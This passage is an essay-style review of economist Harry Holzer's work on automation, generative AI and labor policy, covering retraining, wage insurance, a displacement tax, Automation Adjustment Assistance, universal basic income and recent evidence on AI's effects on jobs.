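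This is a strong case for training a low-wage worker for an open hospital job, but a weaker one for retraining someone who has just lost a job to automation. The Economic Policy Institute argued that education and training would be inadequate for workers displaced by automation, as they had been for displaced factory workers, and that governments should concentrate on creating good jobs and raising wages. Holzer admitted much of this. Most studies of training for displaced workers had not found benefits that justified the cost, and neither had his own two-state study. The exceptions included displaced workers who studied technical or high-demand fields, such as nursing, at community colleges.

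By 2019 Holzer was less certain that education would protect workers. In *The US Labor Market in 2050* (2019), he wrote that AI could take over non-routine tasks in medicine, law, accounting and finance, and that it was unclear whether technical change would keep favoring the educated.

He also reviewed estimates of how many jobs were at risk. A well-known 2013 study had put nearly half of American workers at high risk of automation. Later researchers pointed out that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and estimated much lower shares. The study Holzer trusted most came from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It put 10 percent of American workers at high risk, meaning at least a 70 percent chance that their jobs could be automated. Another 28 percent faced a 50 to 70 percent risk, which would probably mean big changes in their work. Less educated workers still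 faced the greatest risk.

These estimates describe what machines could do, without predicting whether employers would choose to use them. They also depend on computer scientists' views at the time about which tasks were hard to automate. Those included tasks requiring originality or persuasion, which no longer look so hard to automate.

Holzer next wrote about automation at length in *Automation, jobs, and wages* (2022), a chapter in a Brookings book on the digital economy. In a summary for Brookings, *Understanding the impact of automation on workers, jobs, and wages*, he wrote that the new automation "will eliminate millions of jobs" for drivers and retail workers, and for health care workers, lawyers, accountants and other professionals. In 2016 he had said only that displacement could threaten millions more people. The forecast is still imprecise, because with more than 150 million people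 at work in the United States, "millions" could mean a modest addition to ordinary job loss or a very serious disruption.

In 2019 Holzer thought a modest tax on displacing workers might have some appeal, but worried that it would discourage useful movement between jobs. By 2022 he was urging policymakers to consider taxing employers who permanently laid off workers because of automation and subsidizing those who retrained them.

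Holzer still expected cheaper goods to lead to more spending and new jobs, and he still considered education and training the most important response to automation. He also continued to warn that a $15 minimum wage could speed up automation in low-wage regions. But he had come to doubt whether workers could learn new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones.

### Helping workers who do not retrain

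A displaced worker who is 58, disliked school and has only a few years left to work may reasonably decide not to go back. For such workers, Holzer favored wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay they lose by taking a lower-paid job.

In Holzer's 2017 example of wage insurance, a worker who earned $20 an hour can find only a $10 job. The insurance pays half of the difference, bringing the worker's pay to $15 an hour, perhaps for two years. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, the payments total $10,000 a year, unless a cap reduces them. Only workers who take a job receive the payments, which gives people a reason to return to work sooner. When Holzer wrote, the federal program covered only workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to imports. He thought the import rule made little economic sense, since workers who lose their jobs to robots lose just as much.

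Two years may be too short, because the worker in the example is back to half the old wage when the payment ends. In a later Brookings commentary, *The robots are coming. Let's help the middle class get ready*, Holzer suggested a period such as five years. Wage insurance is also in some tension with his earlier finding that low earners did best when they reached better-paying firms. It rewards people for taking a job quickly, and the first job on offer may not be with a good employer.

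Holzer wanted a larger Earned Income Tax Credit for people whose pay stays low. The credit adds to their income through the tax system but gives little to adults without children, and he wanted to expand it for them. Evidence that this would draw more of them into work was mixed. In a New York pilot that offered them a bigger credit, employment rose, but the effect was statistically significant only for women.

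He also supported lifelong learning accounts, in which workers save for training, often with a contribution from an employer or government. Maine and Washington State already had them. The sums are small. Someone who earns $30,000 a year and saves 1 percent would have $3,000 after ten years, before interest or matching. Holzer suggested in 2019 that governments could add more for people who earn less.

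### The dispute over a universal basic income

Some people who expected mass unemployment, including Elon Musk, wanted a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Holzer objected in 2017 that this assumes there will be no work, and that if there is work, a UBI would make people less likely to take it. Wage insurance and the tax credit, by contrast, pay only those who work.

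In 2019 he added that experiments in the 1970s with a guaranteed income, known as a negative income tax, had made not working more attractive. He also objected to the cost, when the country was already setting aside too little for Social Security and Medicare. Paying $1,000 a month to some 250 million adults would cost about $3 trillion a year before any new taxes or savings elsewhere.

Not everyone at Brookings agreed. A 2016 Brookings paper listed a basic income among the ways to avoid a "permanent underclass" as technology spread. The best argument for a basic income starts from Holzer's testimony to Congress that displacement might outpace the creation of new jobs for years. Wage insurance and the Earned Income Tax Credit do nothing for people who cannot find any job. A universal basic income would reach them, and no official would have to decide whether automation had caused their job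 loss.

Supporters of a UBI can also question the comparison with the 1970s experiments. Families in those experiments lost part of their payment as they earned more, which discouraged work. People would keep all of a UBI when they took a job, although the taxes to pay for it would discourage some work too.

Holzer told Congress that if displacement outpaced hiring, the government could spend more on roads and bridges and subsidize jobs in public agencies and private firms. For a slump of a few years, this is better than a universal basic income (UBI) because it costs less and keeps people in work. If paid work became permanently scarce, the government would have to keep creating jobs indefinitely, and there would be much less reason to worry that a UBI would discourage people from working.

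## Writing on generative AI, 2023–2026

On March 11, 2025, the University of Notre Dame held a workshop in Washington on AI and labor policy. The report that followed in September, *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, by Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, lists Holzer among its 17 authors. According to its list of contributions, he worked on the executive summary and five of the nine sections: the introduction, existing labor policy, education and training, the safety net, and help for particular regions and industries. His name comes first only on education and training, and does not appear on the sections about what AI can do and what researchers have found about its effects on jobs.

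Holzer wrote the education and training section with Rebecca Hinds and Michael Horrigan. Some of its proposals, such as lifelong learning accounts and training that colleges plan with employers, also appear in his earlier work. Newer ones include teaching students how to use AI, digital records of skills that workers can carry from job to job, and loans that students repay only once they earn enough. The three acknowledge that most of their proposals have not yet been rigorously evaluated.

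The safety-net section, which Holzer wrote with four others, gives governments three options. They can wait for clear signs of disruption, expand benefits in advance, or write triggers into law, so that benefits grow automatically when job losses pass a set level and shrink afterward. Triggers are attractive because Congress would not have to agree first on how bad AI will be. But someone has to choose the statistic that activates them, and the national unemployment rate could stay low while one group of workers does badly.

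### Graduates and workers without degrees

Holzer's own views are clearer in *The AI-Jobs Paradox*, his essay for the journal *Democracy*, written after the summer of 2025. Earlier waves of automation mostly hurt workers without degrees. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do much of the writing, calculating and data analysis that employers have paid graduates to do. He had raised this possibility in February 2024, in *Job Loss, Displacement and AI*. By the time of the essay, he saw a possible early sign of it in unemployment among entry-level graduates, which was unusually high in 2025, at 4.6 percent. He thought a soft labor market and nervous employers also played a part.

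Holzer expected graduates to notice the threat sooner than other workers and learn new tasks. He also thought employers, who already spend more on training graduates, would be more willing to keep them, so he did not conclude that graduates would end up worst off. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, offers some support for this view, based on workers' savings, age, skills and local job opportunities. Of 37.1 million workers highly exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in jobs where people on average had a high capacity to manage a job change. Another 6.1 million lacked that capacity. They were mainly clerical and administrative workers, part of what Holzer calls the old middle, and 86 percent of them were women.

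Holzer was more hopeful than most about workers without degrees. He thought AI might help a mechanic find the fault in a machine, or a nursing assistant judge what a patient needs. Many of these workers lack the reading and writing skills that better-paid jobs require, and AI could make up for some of that. If so, it might narrow the gap between workers with degrees and those without.

The evidence for this is thin. Lee and colleagues describe three experiments, in programming, professional writing and customer support, in which people with AI tools saved between 14 and 56 percent of their time, with the largest gains among less experienced people. But only customer support is much like the jobs Holzer had in mind. A German study in the same report found that AI was associated with lower wages for low-skilled workers in exposed industries and higher wages for high-skilled ones.

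AI also threatens the route by which low earners get ahead. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, counted over 15 million workers without four-year degrees in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them were in "gateway" occupations, where people have usually built the skills to move into better-paid work. Almost half of the pathways from those jobs to higher-paying ones were highly exposed. Holzer's research with Census records had found that low earners who escaped low pay usually did so by moving to a better employer, so AI that makes them more productive in their current jobs won't help them much if the jobs they hoped to move into disappear.

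Holzer's main worry about AI, compared with older machines, is that it keeps improving. A factory worker who learned to maintain robots could expect the skill to last for years. But AI may soon replace a skill that now complements it, and workers may feel they are on a treadmill. He gives the example of people who trained as programmers a few years ago and have begun to see AI do the same work. He now thinks even educated workers might find it harder to keep up in the race between education and technology.

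### Grants for AI that helps workers

Holzer wanted government to influence which AI products companies build as well as how workers respond to them. He expected employers to ask for AI that cuts labor costs, and developers to supply it. Federal grants would instead reward developers for tools that a wide range of workers can use, especially those without degrees.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a related case in February 2026. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026). That goal is sensible, but a grant officer would find it hard to apply as a rule. Software that lets a nursing assistant assess patients complements the assistant but may substitute for a nurse. And because AI keeps improving, a tool that needs a skilled user at first may not need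 one later. Grants could hardly redirect an industry whose largest companies are worth around a trillion dollars, so they would probably do the most good in fields that commercial developers neglect.

### The displacement tax

Holzer's displacement tax would charge employers a fee for each worker they permanently lay off when they automate. He modeled it on the unemployment insurance tax, which employers pay at a higher rate if they lay off more people. He argued that permanent layoffs cost society much more than temporary ones. In 2024 he noted that displaced workers who find new jobs often earn 20 to 30 percent less than before, and that many older ones never return to formal work. Because employers do not bear most of these costs, they lay off more people than they otherwise would.

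The proceeds would help pay for retraining, so the policy would affect the employer's choice from both sides. A firm that needs someone for a new task will retrain a current worker if

retraining cost − subsidy < cost of hiring a replacement + displacement tax.

If retraining a worker costs a firm $12,000 and hiring someone who already has the skill costs $8,000, the firm will hire. With a $2,000 subsidy for retraining and a $3,000 tax on replacement, retraining costs the firm $10,000 and replacement costs it $11,000, so it will keep the worker it has.

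The tax works only if there is still a job to retrain for, so it would be more effective where AI changes jobs than where it eliminates them. A firm that can save a $60,000 salary every year will readily pay a $3,000 tax, and a tax large enough to stop it would discourage firms from adopting AI or hiring people, which Holzer wanted to avoid. He makes a similar point in the introduction he co-wrote for the Notre Dame report. If AI takes over 20 to 30 percent of a worker's tasks, the employer has a reason to help that worker adapt, but at 70 to 80 percent the reason may be much weaker.

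Holzer also suggested making tax write-offs for new equipment a little less generous, because they reward firms for replacing people with machines. This change would be simpler to administer, but it would also raise the cost of equipment that helps workers.

### Automation Adjustment Assistance

Holzer proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance for people who lose their jobs anyway. He based it on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that paid for training and provided income support beyond unemployment insurance for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Congress did not renew it after 2022, and the program no longer takes new petitions.

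Economists long considered the trade program fairly ineffective. Holzer thought newer research showed better results, especially for workers who got more guidance and trained for jobs in demand. In 2024 he cited an unusually well-designed study by Benjamin Hyman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Hyman found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end.

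An August 2026 review of 56 randomized studies of job-training programs is less encouraging about retraining in general. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, found that the programs raised employment by about 2 percentage points and earnings by $800 a year, according to a summary in Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs. The programs cost about $13,000 per person on average, so a worker's extra earnings would take about 16 years to match the cost, if the gain lasted that long.

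A few sector-based programs raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, which supports Holzer's long-standing preference for them. But attempts to copy them have often failed, and Roodman and Massenkoff warned that the programs were not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to recover their old incomes. This is a serious problem for Holzer's plan, because he thinks AI may harm graduates especially. Roodman and Massenkoff called the evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance limited, but still thought the model worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI, mainly because it gives them time to recover.

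It is difficult to demonstrate that AI caused a job loss, because a company can start using AI without leaving any public record, whereas imports pass through customs. The reasons companies give for layoffs don't help much either. In May 2026 Meta laid off 8,000 people and cited a shift toward AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that some observers see such announcements as "AI washing," in which a company blames AI for cuts it needed because it had hired too many people.

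Holzer's two proposals would make it harder to find out whether AI caused a layoff. A company that now likes to tell investors about AI would have a reason to deny that AI was the cause, to avoid a tax, and its former workers would have a reason to claim that it was, to get benefits.

In his 2024 paper, Holzer suggested using the quarterly pay records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Once researchers had identified firms that use AI, they could use these records to see almost immediately which workers those firms were hiring, keeping and letting go. The records would be very useful for measuring AI's overall effect. They might show that firms using AI shed more clerks than similar firms did, but they could not show which clerks lost their jobs because of AI.

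The Notre Dame report's safety-net section suggests a simpler approach, which is to raise unemployment taxes on employers with more permanent layoffs and lengthen benefits for the people they lay off, whatever the cause. Firms that had lost their customers would also pay the higher taxes. But a program for AI alone would have the kind of restriction Holzer had objected to in wage insurance, which covered only job losses from imports.

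### Has AI eliminated many jobs?

Holzer wrote in an essay that he did not find predictions of massive job disappearance credible. His argument rests largely on history. Americans feared mass unemployment from computers around 1960 and from outsourcing in the 2000s, and neither fear came true. When he wrote, there were still about as many vacant jobs as unemployed people. Holzer also discussed a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He did so in October 2025 on *The Impact of AI on Labor with Harry Holzer*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

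So far the overall figures support his view, but young workers in exposed occupations have fallen further behind. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that in the summer of 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 13 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed occupations. According to Work Shift, the gap had grown to 19 percent a year later. The Stanford team could not establish that AI was the cause.

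Other economists have reached different results, which Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* compares. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations. They also found that the decline began in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

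The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. The household survey is much smaller than the payroll data the Stanford team used, so it provides little information about narrow age groups. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never found one does not count toward any occupation. If employers respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, the effect could easily fail to show up in that survey. Human resources executives describe something like this, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. They see the effects of AI more in combined roles and positions left unfilled.

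The timing of the fall in job postings is a stronger objection. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Hiring was also weak across much of the economy in 2025, as Holzer described in his *Forbes* columns, which mostly covered the monthly jobs reports. Weak hiring always hurts people looking for a first job. But interest rates had jumped several years before 2026, and that does not obviously explain why the gap for exposed young workers kept growing. AI probably caused some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

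Even forecasts that sound mild could mean a lot of displacement. AEI's *The AI jobs bloodbath that keeps getting postponed* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will displace 6 to 7 percent of current jobs, which is about 10 million in the United States. Spread over ten years, that would be about a million a year, roughly doubling the ordinary displacement of about a million workers a year given in Holzer's 2024 paper. Total employment could keep growing, and Holzer would be right that jobs had not disappeared, but the programs he wants to build on would have to serve twice as many people.

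### Judgment, empathy and creativity

Holzer's optimism also depended on his view that people would long remain better than AI at judgment, empathy, creativity and handling social situations. He therefore expected them to keep an advantage in care work, creative jobs, and in medicine, law and finance, where someone has to think carefully before acting.

Part of this forecast already looks wrong. In *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated December 4. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Constructing such spheres is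 creative work by any ordinary standard. Social skill is not safe either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results don't settle the question for most jobs. A computer can't check a manager's decision about whom to promote the way it can check a proof. Persuading someone to donate is also different from caring about them, although a good canvasser needs some of a good nurse's ability to read people.

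A better argument for Holzer's view is that people may keep some jobs even after AI can do them better. A patient may want a human nurse. The law may require a person to answer for a decision, and Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that regulation has slowed the use of AI in health care and auditing. But these reasons protect particular jobs, while Holzer wanted schools to teach judgment, critical thinking and communication to everyone because these skills complement AI. If AI becomes good at them too, workers will have to keep learning new skills, as they do in programming.

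### Employer power and the marginalization of workers

The Economic Policy Institute argues instead that technology threatens workers mainly because employers have so much more power, and that workers who could bargain on equal terms would share in the gains. In 2023, for example, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won rules on how studios could use AI. But just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

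Holzer accepts part of this argument. He wants workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI, through unions or other means, and he would enlarge the tax breaks for employee stock ownership so that workers share in the profits. He puts these ideas near the end of a long list in his essay, while the Institute puts bargaining power first. The difference matters because a displacement tax makes layoffs more expensive but leaves the decision to the employer.

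The Institute's view is persuasive about who gets the gains when employers still need their workers, but less helpful if employers stop needing them. The Hollywood strike worked because the studios could not make their shows without writers.

That is closer to the concern of Gene Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council when Holzer was at the Labor Department. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, also published in *Democracy*, Sperling asks whether AI might not only disrupt millions of jobs but also push people to the margins of the workforce. He says the answer is uncertain, but he takes the possibility of a world with far less work seriously and wants policy to start from people's well-being and dignity.

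Holzer has no real plan for what to do if the extreme forecasts turn out to be right. He still prefers publicly subsidized jobs to a universal basic income, and would let people hold those jobs only for a limited time. The safety-net section he co-wrote for the Notre Dame report is somewhat more open to a basic income, and recommends studying one now in case those forecasts come true.
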